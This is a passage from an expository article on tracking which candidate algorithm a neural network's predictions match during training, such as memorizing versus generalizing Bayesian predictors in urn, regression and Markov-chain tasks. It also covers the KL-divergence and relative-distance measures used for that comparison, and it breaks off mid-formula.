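# Tracking Which Candidate Algorithm a Model's Behavior Matches During Training

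## Why a low training loss does not show which algorithm was learned

Several quite different rules can fit the examples a neural network is trained on. The loss, the usual measure of training progress, is the network's average error on those examples, so two networks with the same loss may follow rules that give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. To find out which rule a network has learned, researchers sometimes write the plausible rules as explicit programs, called candidate predictors, each of which gives a definite output for every input. They then compare the network's outputs with each program's outputs at many points during training.

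Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small networks to label strings of parentheses true or false. At least two rules fit their training data. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. Under the nesting rule, it is true if each opening parenthesis can be paired with a later closing one, with none left over. The string (()()) passes both tests and ((() fails both. The one million training examples included no strings like ))((, which passes the count but fails the nesting check, so both rules give the correct label for every example.

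All 270 of their networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. On the withheld kind, most of the networks fell into two groups, one accepting nearly all the strings and the other rejecting most of them. The networks differed in size and training settings, but the split can occur without those differences. *Patterning* (2026) repeated the task with 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples, and most learned to count while a minority learned to check the nesting. Training accuracy does not distinguish the two groups. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) poses the general question to mathematicians as an open problem: of all the algorithms that fit the training data, which does training select?

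### Next-token prediction, checkpoints and in-context learning

Most of the work on candidate predictors concerns networks that predict sequences of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or, in the simplest experiments, the results of coin tosses. The network takes the tokens so far, called the context, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit, and if it gave that token one eighth, the loss is 3 bits. The training loss is the average of these losses over many predictions.

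The networks are usually transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer's attention layers compare each position in the context with the others and retrieve what is relevant, and further layers process what was retrieved. To compare a transformer with a candidate algorithm, though, we can treat it as just a function from a context to a list of probabilities, so it can be compared with any rule that turns a context into such a list.

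A transformer's weights, its millions of adjustable numbers, determine which function it computes. Training changes them in small steps that tend to lower the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and a series of checkpoints lets a researcher test the network as it was at step 1,000 or step 50,000. The loss curve is a poor substitute for these tests. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) describes a run in which the loss fell smoothly while the best-matching candidate changed. The curve is sometimes more informative. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports that it flattened for a while near the loss of one candidate or another. But a researcher can interpret such a plateau only after working out the candidates' losses.

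In a second kind of learning, called in-context learning, the network picks up a task from the examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Suppose there are several urns, each with its own mix of colored balls. Someone picks an urn and draws balls one at a time, putting each back, and the network predicts the next color. After a hundred draws, a good forecaster can estimate the mix fairly well and predicts much better than it did at the start. Each urn is one task, and the number of distinct tasks used in training is the task diversity, D. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on this game, among others, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, and varied D from 4 to 4,096.

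### Prior, posterior and prediction

Two forecasters can both learn from context and still disagree because they start from different assumptions. In Bayesian statistics, these assumptions are described by a prior, which lists the possibilities and how likely each one is before any data arrive. The posterior is the same list updated after the data arrive, with more weight on the possibilities that made those data likely. A posterior prediction is the average of the forecasts under each possibility, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

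*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) compares two priors for a coin's chance of heads. Under the first, the chance is either 20 or 80 percent, with equal probability. Under the second, every value between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. Suppose ten tosses give six heads. An 80 percent coin is sixteen times as likely as a 20 percent coin to produce that result, so the first prior gives a weighted average forecast of about 0.76 for heads on the next toss. The second prior gives 7/12, or about 0.58. Both forecasts are correct applications of Bayes' rule to the same ten tosses.

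The two priors correspond to two candidate algorithms that recur throughout this field. A memorizing predictor is a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the tasks seen in training, here a pair of coins. A generalizing predictor uses the whole distribution from which the training tasks came as its prior. Memorizing here means storing the tasks, so the sequence being predicted may still be entirely new.

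The two Bayesian predictors have almost the same loss on the familiar coins, which have biases of 20 and 80 percent. Feder and Urbanke scored both on these coins and found a total difference of 2.29 bits over 256 predictions. That is less than 0.01 bits per toss, compared with an unavoidable 0.72 bits from the coin's randomness. (Two transformers, one trained under each prior, differed by 2.293 bits on the same sequences, so the networks had learned even this small distinction.) The difference is much larger on a fair coin. The predictor with only two coins in its prior soon forecasts near 0.8 or near 0.2, since its prior has nothing in between, and its loss is then about 0.32 bits per toss higher than the correct forecast's. The other predictor settles near 0.5, where its loss is almost as low as the correct forecast's.

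### Measuring how far apart two forecasts are

Comparing a network with a candidate calls for a measure of distance between two lists of probabilities. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For forecasts P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens x. In words, it is the average number of extra bits a forecaster loses by using Q when the outcomes in fact follow P. It is zero when the two forecasts are equal and positive otherwise.

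After six heads in ten tosses, the two forecasts for heads are 0.765 and 0.583. With the first as P, heads contributes 0.765 × log₂(0.765/0.583), or about 0.299, and tails contributes 0.235 × log₂(0.235/0.417), or about −0.194. The divergence is their sum, 0.105 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.116 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, and researchers have to state which direction they calculated or average the two.

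If the test sequences come from the same source as the training sequences, a network's average loss exceeds that of the ideal Bayesian predictor by exactly the average KL divergence between their forecasts, an identity that Feder and Urbanke use throughout. A network whose loss is close to the lowest possible must therefore give nearly ideal outputs on contexts of the kind it was trained on. A low loss is evidence of this if someone has calculated the lowest possible loss. The identity does not constrain the network's outputs on other kinds of contexts.

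### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution if it was generated by a task in the training set, and out-of-distribution if it was generated by any other task. For example, a new series of draws from an urn used in training is in-distribution, while draws from a newly filled urn are out-of-distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues tested their networks on 500 in-distribution sequences and 500 out-of-distribution sequences, with each out-of-distribution sequence coming from a different unseen task.

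The second term covers less than it may suggest. A new urn in these experiments has the same colors as the old ones and a mixture chosen in the same way, so it is a new instance of a familiar sort of problem. The parentheses experiments have no set of tasks to go beyond, and there Li and colleagues apply the term to the kind of string they had left out of training.

*Facts in Stats* (2025) explains in terms of minima why a model can have a low in-distribution loss but a high out-of-distribution loss. When the training contexts are not diverse, training can end at a solution that minimizes the in-distribution loss but does poorly on new contexts. Other solutions would minimize both losses, but the in-distribution loss does not favor them. With more diverse contexts, training did reach a solution that was good for both. The study leaves open whether greater diversity eliminates the poor solutions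 or only makes the good ones easier to find.

### The method in five steps

The comparison of a network with candidate predictors runs as follows.

1. **Write the candidates.** The researcher lists the strategies the network might plausibly use and turns each into a rule with a definite output. Gibson and colleagues worked with sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, and wrote four candidates. Two memorize the training tasks and two do not; within each pair, one uses only the frequencies of single symbols and the other the frequencies of neighboring pairs.

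2. **Choose the inputs.** An input is of use only if the candidates disagree on it. After a single toss that comes up heads, the two coin predictors give 0.68 and 0.67, and no realistic measurement on that context would show which of them a network resembles. Six heads in ten tosses is a far better diagnostic input.

3. **Compute each candidate's outputs.** The researcher runs every candidate on the chosen inputs. The candidates do not change during training, so one calculation serves for all the checkpoints.

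4. **Measure the distances at every checkpoint.** Each saved copy of the network receives the same inputs, and the researcher records how far its outputs lie from those of each candidate. Gibson and colleagues gave equal weight to the KL divergence on sequences from training tasks and on sequences from new ones. They repeated the measurement across training times and values of D, which yields a map of where each candidate fits best.

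5. **Examine what no candidate explains.** One candidate is always the nearest, even if all of them are far away. Wurgaft and colleagues found that very early in training neither of their two candidates, nor any blend of them, described the network well, and they set that period aside. Li and colleagues came upon a small third group of networks that neither counted nor checked the nesting of the withheld strings. These went by the first symbol alone.

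The researcher supplies the list of candidate algorithms, and no step in the procedure generates any that are missing. The fifth step can reveal that a candidate is missing, but only if the chosen inputs happen to expose the gap.

### Why the tasks are small and artificial

Researchers use tasks involving coins, urns and parentheses, which are very different from the text that commercial language models learn from, because they can calculate the correct predictions and compare them with the model's. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, observe that natural language offers no true posterior to check a model against, because nobody can write down the prior over everything a paragraph might be about. They therefore build artificial tasks, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels, where a formula gives the correct prediction at every position.

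One of their experiments uses a secret one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The network sees some of the pairs and has to predict the output for a new input. The correct answer is to rule out the outputs already used and spread the probability evenly over the rest, so after 15 pairs each of the five remaining outputs gets a probability of one fifth. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings and training used 100,000, so a network cannot succeed by memorizing the ones it trained on. The urn experiments instead keep D small enough for memorizing to remain a viable strategy.

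Agarwal and colleagues also prove a standard result that explains why Bayesian predictors are the natural candidates. For any context, the forecast with the lowest average loss is a weighted average of the next-token distributions of the tasks that could have produced that context. Each task is weighted by how often it occurs in training and how likely it is to produce the context. By Bayes' rule, this average is the posterior prediction. The theorem identifies the best possible function but does not show whether a real network, with limited size and training, will reach it. When training uses a fixed set of D tasks, the best predictor is the memorizing one, so a network that matches the generalizing predictor has not fully minimized its training loss, unless the two predictors give the same forecasts.

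An ideal predictor can be exact but still hard to compute. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tasks, every token stands for a hidden pair of values, and the ideal predictor has to average over 259,459,200 ways of assigning 16 labels to pairs. A program written for the purpose can do this, but the number of assignments grows very rapidly with the number of labels. The limits they acknowledge in their evidence include the size of their largest networks, about 26 million parameters, and of their largest alphabet, 64 symbols.

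Large language models can be tested on the same artificial tasks, but less precisely. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) trained a small transformer to work out which family of rules had generated its data, and its uncertainty came within 0.01 bits of the ideal. Leading commercial models behaved in a broadly Bayesian way, but their calibration error was about 55 times as large. However, the researchers had only small samples from the commercial models and could see the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, whereas they could see the small transformer's full output. They treat the comparison as showing the direction of the difference but not its size.

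## What counts as a candidate predictor

A candidate predictor is a map from contexts to forecasts, and the steps that produce a forecast are not part of it. For example, two programs might perform ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear rule to noisy data. One solves the whole fitting problem at once by inverting a matrix, and the other updates its answer after each new data point. Both return the same numbers, so they count as one candidate because comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

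Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) took this view in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, which compares transformers with textbook regression methods. They treated a learning algorithm as a map from a set of examples to a predictor, and measured how closely two such maps agree "regardless of the algorithm used to compute this output". The neuroscientist David Marr called this the computational level of analysis, which concerns what a system computes, not the procedure or hardware it uses. A network that matches ridge regression may use either of the two programs, or neither.

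A usable candidate must be a rule that specifies an output for each context. "The network has learned to generalize" does not qualify because it specifies no outputs. The rule includes its settings, so ridge regression with a weak penalty on large weights and ridge regression with a strong penalty are different candidates.

The rule must also give an output on inputs that violate its assumptions. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on tokens that stood for pairs of values according to a fixed table, then tested them with the table scrambled. The ideal predictor for the training data still reads the tokens by the old table. After 1,024 tokens, its loss was 2.299 bits higher than that of a predictor with full knowledge of the source, and the transformer's was 2.309 bits higher. This candidate predicted the test sequences badly but described the transformer well.

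Researchers must be able to compute a candidate predictor. The memorizing predictor, M, needs one likelihood for each training task, so it takes more computation as the task diversity D grows. The generalizing predictor, G, averages over infinitely many tasks, and researchers usually choose the task distribution so that this average has a simple formula. A candidate must also make different predictions from the other candidates on at least some inputs. M and G become harder to tell apart as D grows, because a large sample of tasks resembles the distribution it came from.

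### Balls drawn from urns

In the urn task, each urn is a list of probabilities, one for each of m colors. Wurgaft and colleagues used 8, 12 or 16 colors and drew the lists so that every possible mix was equally likely. Write w_d(k) for the probability of color k in urn d, n_k for the number of balls of color k so far, and n for the total number of balls. The memorizing predictor needs the likelihood of the draws under each training urn,

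L_d = Π_c w_d(c)^(n_c),

where the product runs over the colors. It then averages the urns with these likelihoods as weights:

M(k) = Σ_d L_d w_d(k) / Σ_d L_d.

The generalizing predictor averages over every possible mix. With a uniform prior, this comes down to adding one to each count:

G(k) = (n_k + 1) / (n + m).

(Wurgaft and colleagues print the denominator as the sequence length alone, but the probabilities would then add up to more than one. Feder and Urbanke give the rule with m included.)

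Suppose two training urns contain 20 percent and 80 percent red balls, and the rest are blue. The context is three red balls and one blue. The 20 percent urn produces this sequence with probability 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064, and the 80 percent urn with probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024. The 80 percent urn is therefore sixteen times as likely, so its posterior probability is 16/17, or 0.941, and the other urn's is 0.059. M's forecast for red is 0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2 = 0.765.

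G's forecast is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.667. The add-one rule replaces an integral that gives the same number. Under a uniform prior, a particular sequence with r red and b blue balls has probability r! b!/(r + b + 1)!. This is 1/20 for the four balls in the context and 1/30 for the same four followed by another red. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the forecast, 2/3. A rule that ignores the draws and gives both colors the same chance predicts 0.5.

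Each red multiplies the odds on the 80 percent urn by four, and each blue divides them by four, so M's forecast depends only on how many more reds than blues have been drawn. M therefore gives the same forecast here as after six heads in ten tosses, while G does not. After 300 reds and 100 blues, M predicts 0.8 and G predicts about 0.749.

### Noisy linear regression

In linear regression, the network outputs a single number, not a list of probabilities. A task is a vector w of weights. Each example consists of an input vector x and a target y = w·x + noise, and the network has to predict the target for a new input from the examples so far. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used vectors of eight weights, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise had variance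 σ² = 0.25, and each sequence had up to 16 examples. They trained on squared error, for which the best possible prediction is the posterior mean.

M is then the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. It estimates the weights as

ŵ_M = Σ_i a_i w_i / Σ_i a_i, with a_i = exp[−Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / (2σ²)],

where i runs over the D training tasks and j over the examples in the context. A training task gets a large share if its weights reproduce the targets closely. G is ridge regression:

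ŵ_G = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

The rows of X are the inputs so far, y contains their targets, and I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I pulls the estimate toward zero, the center of the prior, and has less effect as examples accumulate. In both cases the prediction for a new input x is ŵ·x.

dMMSE and ridge regression can give very different estimates, as an example with one weight shows. Suppose the training tasks are the slopes 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the only example so far is x = 1, y = 0.5. The squared errors of the two slopes are 0.25 and 2.25, so their shares in the dMMSE average are in the ratio e^(−0.5) to e^(−4.5), or about 55 to 1, and dMMSE estimates a slope of 0.96. Ridge regression gives 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4. The dMMSE estimate is close to 1 because dMMSE assumes the slope is 1 or −1, and a target of 0.5 then almost certainly came from slope 1 with noise. Ridge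 regression allows any slope, so it can fit the example better with a smaller one.

Researchers can also write candidates that lie between M and G. Raventós and colleagues tested a smoothed dMMSE, whose prior places a narrow Gaussian around each training vector, to represent a network that has stored its tasks imprecisely. They chose the Gaussian width that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still outperformed the smoothed dMMSE at moderate task diversity. This kind of imprecise storage therefore does not explain how well the transformer did on new tasks.

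### A finite mixture of Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. A table of transition probabilities defines each chain. In this task, every training sequence comes from one of D chains. Park and colleagues introduced the task with ten symbols and four candidates. The four candidates of Gibson and colleagues all follow from one Bayesian formula. Each candidate's name indicates its prior, which covers either the training chains (Mem) or the whole distribution of chains (Gen), and its evidence, which is either single-symbol counts (1) or pair counts (2).

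In the table, a is the current symbol, b is a possible next symbol and m is the number of different symbols. The context has n symbols, of which n_b are b. The pair count c_ab is the number of times b has followed a, and c_a is the number of times any symbol has followed a. For training chain k, p_k gives the long-run frequency of each symbol and T_k(a→b) is the probability that b follows a.

The last column gives the forecast for B after the context ABABA, in an example with two symbols and two training chains. One chain repeats its current symbol with probability 0.9, and the other switches with probability 0.9.

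| Predictor | Forecast for b after a | B after ABABA |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | (n_b + 1)/(n + m) | 0.43 |
| 2-Gen | (c_ab + 1)/(c_a + m) | 0.75 |
| 1-Mem | Σ_k U_k T_k(a→b) / Σ_k U_k, where U_k is the product of p_k over all symbols in the context | 0.50 |
| 2-Mem | Σ_k V_k T_k(a→b) / Σ_k V_k, where V_k is p_k of the first symbol times the product of T_k over all neighboring pairs | 0.90 |

The context has two Bs among five symbols, so 1-Gen gives 3/7. B followed both earlier As, so 2-Gen gives 3/4. Each training chain produces As and Bs equally often in the long run, so single-symbol counts cannot distinguish the chains, and 1-Mem averages 0.1 and 0.9 to get 0.5. All four neighboring pairs are switches, which makes the switching chain 6,561 times as likely as the repeating one, so 2-Mem gives almost exactly 0.9.

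The "1" in 1-Mem refers only to the evidence used to identify the chain. After weighting the chains, 1-Mem predicts from their full transition tables, so its prediction depends on the current symbol, unlike 1-Gen's.

2-Mem is the best possible predictor on the training chains. On new chains, the best is 2-Gen, because the next symbol depends only on the current one. The formula for 1-Gen is an approximation. Gibson and colleagues used a uniform prior over long-run frequencies because nobody knows the exact distribution that randomly drawn chains produce. Park and colleagues had used raw frequencies for the same candidate, which would give 2/5 instead of 3/7 in the example. The difference shrinks as the context grows, but on short contexts the two versions are distinct candidates.

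Researchers can compare the candidates before training any network. With 128 training chains, Gibson and colleagues found that 2-Mem comes close to its lowest loss after about 100 symbols, while 1-Mem needs about 1,000. 2-Gen estimates the whole transition table from the context, and its loss becomes comparable to 2-Mem's only at about 10,000 symbols. At a fixed length of 256 symbols, 1-Mem does better than 2-Gen on the training chains when D is small and worse when D is large.

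Researchers use several names for the same pairs. Park and colleagues call memorizing "retrieval" and generalizing "inference". Wurgaft and colleagues point out that the usual terms in studies of classification are "in-weights learning" and "in-context learning".

### Heuristic candidates

Some candidates are heuristic predictors, which ignore part of the available information and are not the best solution to any version of the task. The crudest ignores the context entirely. In the urn task it gives every color the same probability, and in regression it always predicts zero. Wurgaft and colleagues considered such a constant guess as an early strategy but left it out of their main analysis because M and G soon described their networks much better.

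Frequency counting ignores the order of the symbols. In the urn task, the order of the draws carries no information, and counting with one added to each count is exactly G. In the Markov task, the same rule is a heuristic. Counting without the added one is a separate candidate. After three reds and one blue, it gives red a probability of 0.75, which is closer to M's 0.765 than to G's 0.667, although the rule stores no urns. After a single red ball, it predicts red with certainty, which neither M nor G ever does.

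For regression, a common heuristic is one step of gradient descent, the method used to train networks. The weights start at zero and move a short way in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. With step size α, this gives ŵ = 2αXᵀy. This is the ridge formula with a constant in place of the inverse matrix, so the rule does not correct for inputs that point in similar directions. In the one-weight example, a step size of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.1.

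Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer with a small, fixed number of layers can carry out a step of gradient descent, but this is not evidence that a trained transformer does so. On noise-free regression problems with eight weights, the predictions of their 16-layer transformer closely matched ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without the penalty, and matched one step of gradient descent much less closely. The best-matching candidate changed with the depth of the network and the amount of noise.

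### Informed Bayes as a reference

Feder and Urbanke (October 2026) gave a general name, informed Bayes, to the best predictor for a known kind of source. Its formula contains the source family (say, coins or Markov chains) and the prior from which each sequence's parameters come. It does not contain the parameters of the current sequence, such as the bias of the coin now in use, and has to infer them from the context. If P_θ(x) is the probability of a sequence x under parameters θ, and π is the prior, then

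Q(x) = ∫ P_θ(x) π(dθ), and the forecast for the next token b is Q(xb)/Q(x).

The ratio of 1/30 to 1/20 in the urn example is an instance of this definition. The definition covers both M and G, and the prior determines which one it gives.

A Bayesian reference is more useful alongside a less informed predictor. In Feder and Urbanke's task, 16 labels stand for hidden pairs of values, and the less informed predictor treats the labels as an ordinary Markov chain. After 1,024 tokens, its loss was 0.124 bits above that of a predictor with full knowledge of the source, while the informed Bayes predictor's loss was 0.038 bits above. Two-layer transformers were 0.143 and 0.134 bits above the same baseline in two runs, so they did no better than the predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training were only 0.040 bits above it. Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement in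 loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

They expect the correspondence to fail when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources. They write that there is then no informed Bayes to imitate, and cite the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues as an example. For a fixed list of D tasks, the formula still gives M, but it is an open question whether a network trained on the list will come to resemble M or G.

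### The dispute over the word "Bayesian"

Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on up to about 64 regression tasks performed like dMMSE. Transformers trained on more tasks came closer to ridge regression, doing much better than dMMSE on new tasks and slightly worse on the training tasks. The researchers call this behavior non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks, and conclude that Bayesian inference over those tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. They also describe ridge regression as a Bayesian estimator with a Gaussian prior. They were surprised that the networks approached this estimator even though the training loss rewards matching dMMSE.

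Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the right question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. G is optimal for the distribution the training tasks came from, so a network that matches G makes Bayesian forecasts with that distribution as its prior. Park and colleagues had said the same about their retrieval and inference candidates. Wurgaft and colleagues add that if training starts with a preference for simple predictors, choosing G over M can also be Bayesian for a while, even though M fits the training data better, because M has to store every task and G does not.

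Some behavior is not Bayesian under any prior, even though a researcher who may pick the prior after seeing the outputs can make many kinds of behavior fit. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), whose work Feder and Urbanke summarize, derived a condition that any Bayesian predictor must meet when the order of the data does not matter: its forecast must not drift, on average, as it continues a sequence with its own predictions. G meets this condition in the urn example. Its forecast of 2/3 for red becomes 5/7 after another red and 4/7 after a blue, and the weighted average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3. Falck and colleagues found violations of the condition in large language models.

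For the regression networks, the two groups agree on the formulas and on which tasks each estimator is best for. They disagree about which prior should be the standard, and measuring outputs cannot settle that. Outputs can, however, provide evidence about the supposed preference for simplicity. Wurgaft and colleagues express this preference as a formula with three adjustable constants. They fit the constants to the outputs of trained networks, then test the formula on combinations of training time and D that they left out of the fit.

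## How the match between a model and a candidate is measured

Researchers need a numerical score to track which candidate a network resembles. An absolute distance measures how far the network's outputs are from one candidate's outputs, regardless of the other candidates. Other scores place the network between two candidates or fit a blend of several. These measures can give very different impressions of the same network.

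### Explaining a network's accuracy with a simpler rule

An early study of this kind, *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019), measured how much of a network's accuracy a linear classifier could explain as training went on. It did not compare their outputs directly. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method.) A linear classifier multiplies each input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, by a fixed weight and picks one of two labels according to the total.

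Write Y for the correct label, F for the network's label and L for the linear classifier's label. The mutual information I(F;Y) is the number of bits that F reveals about Y, and I(F;Y|L) is the number of bits it reveals to someone who already knows L. The performance correlation is the difference:

μ(F;L) = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L).

If μ equals I(F;Y), the network's label is no help in predicting the correct label once the linear classifier's label is known.

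The experiments used two-class tasks made from handwritten digits, small photographs and artificial data. Early in training, μ stayed close to I(F;Y) until the network performed about as well as the linear classifier. After that, the network kept improving while μ leveled off, so the network retained the part of its performance that the linear classifier explained.

On one photograph task, the linear classifier explained 80 percent of the network's mutual information at the end of the early phase. A random classifier that was equally informative about the labels explained only 31 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the linear classifier, because several linear classifiers were equally good on this task and the researchers chose the one that best fit the network. The pattern was the same on the other tasks, which each had a single best linear classifier.

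μ can be high even when the two sets of labels differ. Suppose a network copies the linear classifier's label but flips it at random one time in ten. The linear classifier then explains all of the network's success, although the two disagree on a tenth of the inputs.

### Squared differences in predictions and in weights

Akyürek and colleagues compared outputs directly, using regression problems. For two learning algorithms A₁ and A₂, their squared prediction difference is

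SPD(A₁, A₂) = E[(A₁(C)(x′) − A₂(C)(x′))²],

where C is a context of examples, x′ is a new input and E is the average over both. Their second measure, the implicit linear weight difference, compares the rules that the algorithms appear to have inferred from the context. After showing an algorithm the context, the researcher collects its predictions ŷ_i on many new inputs x′_i and finds the linear rule that fits them best:

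ŵ_A = the w that minimizes Σ_i (ŷ_i − w·x′_i)².

The implicit linear weight difference is then the average of ‖ŵ_A₁ − ŵ_A₂‖².

In the earlier example with one weight, dMMSE estimated a slope of 0.96 and ridge regression a slope of 0.4, so the squared weight difference is about 0.32. If the new inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared prediction difference on that context is also about 0.32. The two measures can differ when a network's predictions are not linear in the new input, because the weight difference compares only the closest linear rules.

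Their 16-layer transformer closely matched ordinary least squares on noise-free problems, with a squared prediction difference, scaled by the number of weights, below 0.01 for almost any number of examples up to 40. Copying the targets of the most similar earlier inputs matched the transformer much less well, as did one step of gradient descent.

The most informative contexts had fewer than eight examples. The problems had eight weights, so many weight vectors fitted such a context perfectly. Ordinary least squares gives the shortest of these vectors, and the transformer's predictions were consistent with it. When the researchers added noise, the predictions best matched ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty at every noise level they tested. This penalty is σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the variance of the true weights.

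Transformers with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to ordinary least squares. One-layer transformers were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though they were "not well-approximated in an absolute sense" by it.

These experiments compared networks at the end of training. Every context came from a newly drawn weight vector, so the networks had no fixed set of training tasks to memorize. Later studies measured the distances at successive checkpoints and at different values of the task diversity D, tested networks on both seen and unseen tasks, and fitted blends of candidates.

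### KL divergence on seen and unseen tasks

For networks that output probabilities, KL divergence usually replaces the squared difference. Gibson and colleagues first average it over the N positions in a sequence,

K = (1/N) Σ_n KL(candidate's forecast at n ‖ network's forecast at n),

and then give seen and unseen tasks equal weight:

distance = ½ E_seen[K] + ½ E_unseen[K].

They estimated the first average from 8 × D sequences and the second from 2,048.

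Combining the two averages can hide a good match on one kind of task. In a variant where each symbol had only a few likely successors, the training loss showed that the networks reached 2-Mem, the best memorizing predictor, but the combined distance did not show this. The researchers think this is probably because 2-Mem makes extreme forecasts on unseen chains. If a candidate is almost certain of a symbol that the network gives a probability of 0.001, that forecast adds about 10 bits to the sum. A few such forecasts on unseen chains can outweigh close agreement on the training chains. Reporting the two averages separately would avoid the problem.

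The result could also depend on the direction of the divergence, but Park and colleagues computed both directions for their Markov-chain networks and found nearly identical regions of close agreement. Wurgaft and colleagues used the average of the two directions, called the symmetrized KL divergence.

### The gap to informed Bayes in bits

Feder and Urbanke measure a network's distance from the ideal predictor through its loss. A predictor's regret after t tokens is its expected extra loss compared with a forecaster who knows the true parameters of the sequence:

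r(t) = E[KL(P‖Q)],

where P is the true distribution of the next token and Q is the predictor's forecast. The gap to informed Bayes is the difference between two regrets:

Δ(t) = r_network(t) − r_Bayes(t) = E[log₂(Q_Bayes(x)/Q_network(x))],

where x is the token that actually comes next. The second form needs only the probabilities that the two predictors gave to that token.

On sequences distributed like the training data, the gap is the average KL divergence between the two forecasts, so it is zero only when they agree. This no longer holds if the researcher fixes some of the parameters, for example by testing only one kind of coin. Informed Bayes may not be the best predictor for that coin, so the gap can be negative. It can also be close to zero when the forecasts differ. If the true chance of red is 0.6, forecasts of 0.667 and 0.53 both lose about 0.014 bits, so the gap is almost zero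 even though the KL divergence from the first to the second is 0.055 bits.

Feder and Urbanke score both predictors on the same sequences and subtract one loss from the other on each sequence before averaging. An unusual sequence tends to raise both losses, so the subtraction cancels much of this chance variation. They also give a standard error for the average difference, which estimates how much that average would vary from one test sample to another.

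### Relative distance

Wurgaft and colleagues wanted a single number that shows whether a network is closer to the memorizing predictor M or to the generalizing predictor G. For a network h and a distance d, such as the Euclidean distance or the symmetrized KL divergence, they compute

r = [d(h,G) − d(h,M)] / d(G,M), and relative distance = (r + 1)/2.

The result is 0 if the network's outputs equal G's and 1 if they equal M's.

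In the urn example, the context is three red balls and one blue. Given this context, M forecasts red with probability 0.765 and G with probability 0.667. The table scores four possible networks, where the distance between two forecasts is the difference between their probabilities for red.

| Network's forecast for red | Distance from G | Distance from M | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.065 | 0.34 |
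| 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.015 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.265 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.233 | 0.135 | 1 |

The network that outputs 0.70 lies about a third of the way from G to M, so its relative distance of 0.34 describes it well. With the symmetrized KL divergence, it would be 0.33. But a network that outputs 0.5 for every context has a relative distance of 0 here, the same as G, even though its forecast is 0.167 away from G's. M's forecast is only 0.098 away from G's, so this network imitates G less closely than M does. Similarly, the network that outputs 0.90 has a relative distance of 1 although it is far from M.

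The formula gives an accurate position only if the network lies on the line between the two candidates, an assumption that Wurgaft and colleagues state. With the symmetrized KL divergence, the network that outputs 0.5 has a raw score of −1.56, which would show a researcher that the assumption fails. But they set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1, which hides the failure. They report that scores outside this range were rare but noticeable, for example when a regression network made the same prediction for every input early in training. With Euclidean distance, raw scores never fall outside this range, even when the network is off the line, because by the triangle inequality the distances to G and M cannot differ by more than the distance between G and M.

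A score in the middle of the range can also mislead, because a network far from both M and G can get the same score as an even blend of the two. Suppose M gives three colors probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and G gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A network that outputs 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 is equally far from both, so its relative distance is 0.5. An even blend would output 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and its relative distance is also 0.5.

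Wurgaft and colleagues excluded the earliest part of training. They blended M and G in the proportions given by the relative distance, measured the network's error as its distance from that blend, and analyzed the network only after this error had come close to its minimum. For the urn task, the cutoff was 20 percent of the way from the smallest error to the largest. Because the cutoff depends on the network's own errors, any network meets it at some point, even one that never comes close to a blend of M and G.

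Absolute distances therefore have to appear beside relative ones, and Wurgaft and colleagues plot both. The absolute distances show whether the relative distance changed because the network moved closer to one candidate or only because it moved away from the other.

### Mixture weights

Park and colleagues had four candidates for their Markov-chain task, so a score between two endpoints was not enough. Their method, linear interpolation of algorithms, finds the blend of candidates that best reproduces the network's forecasts. It chooses mixture weights w_a to minimize

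E‖p_network − Σ_a w_a p_a‖², with every w_a ≥ 0 and Σ_a w_a = 1,

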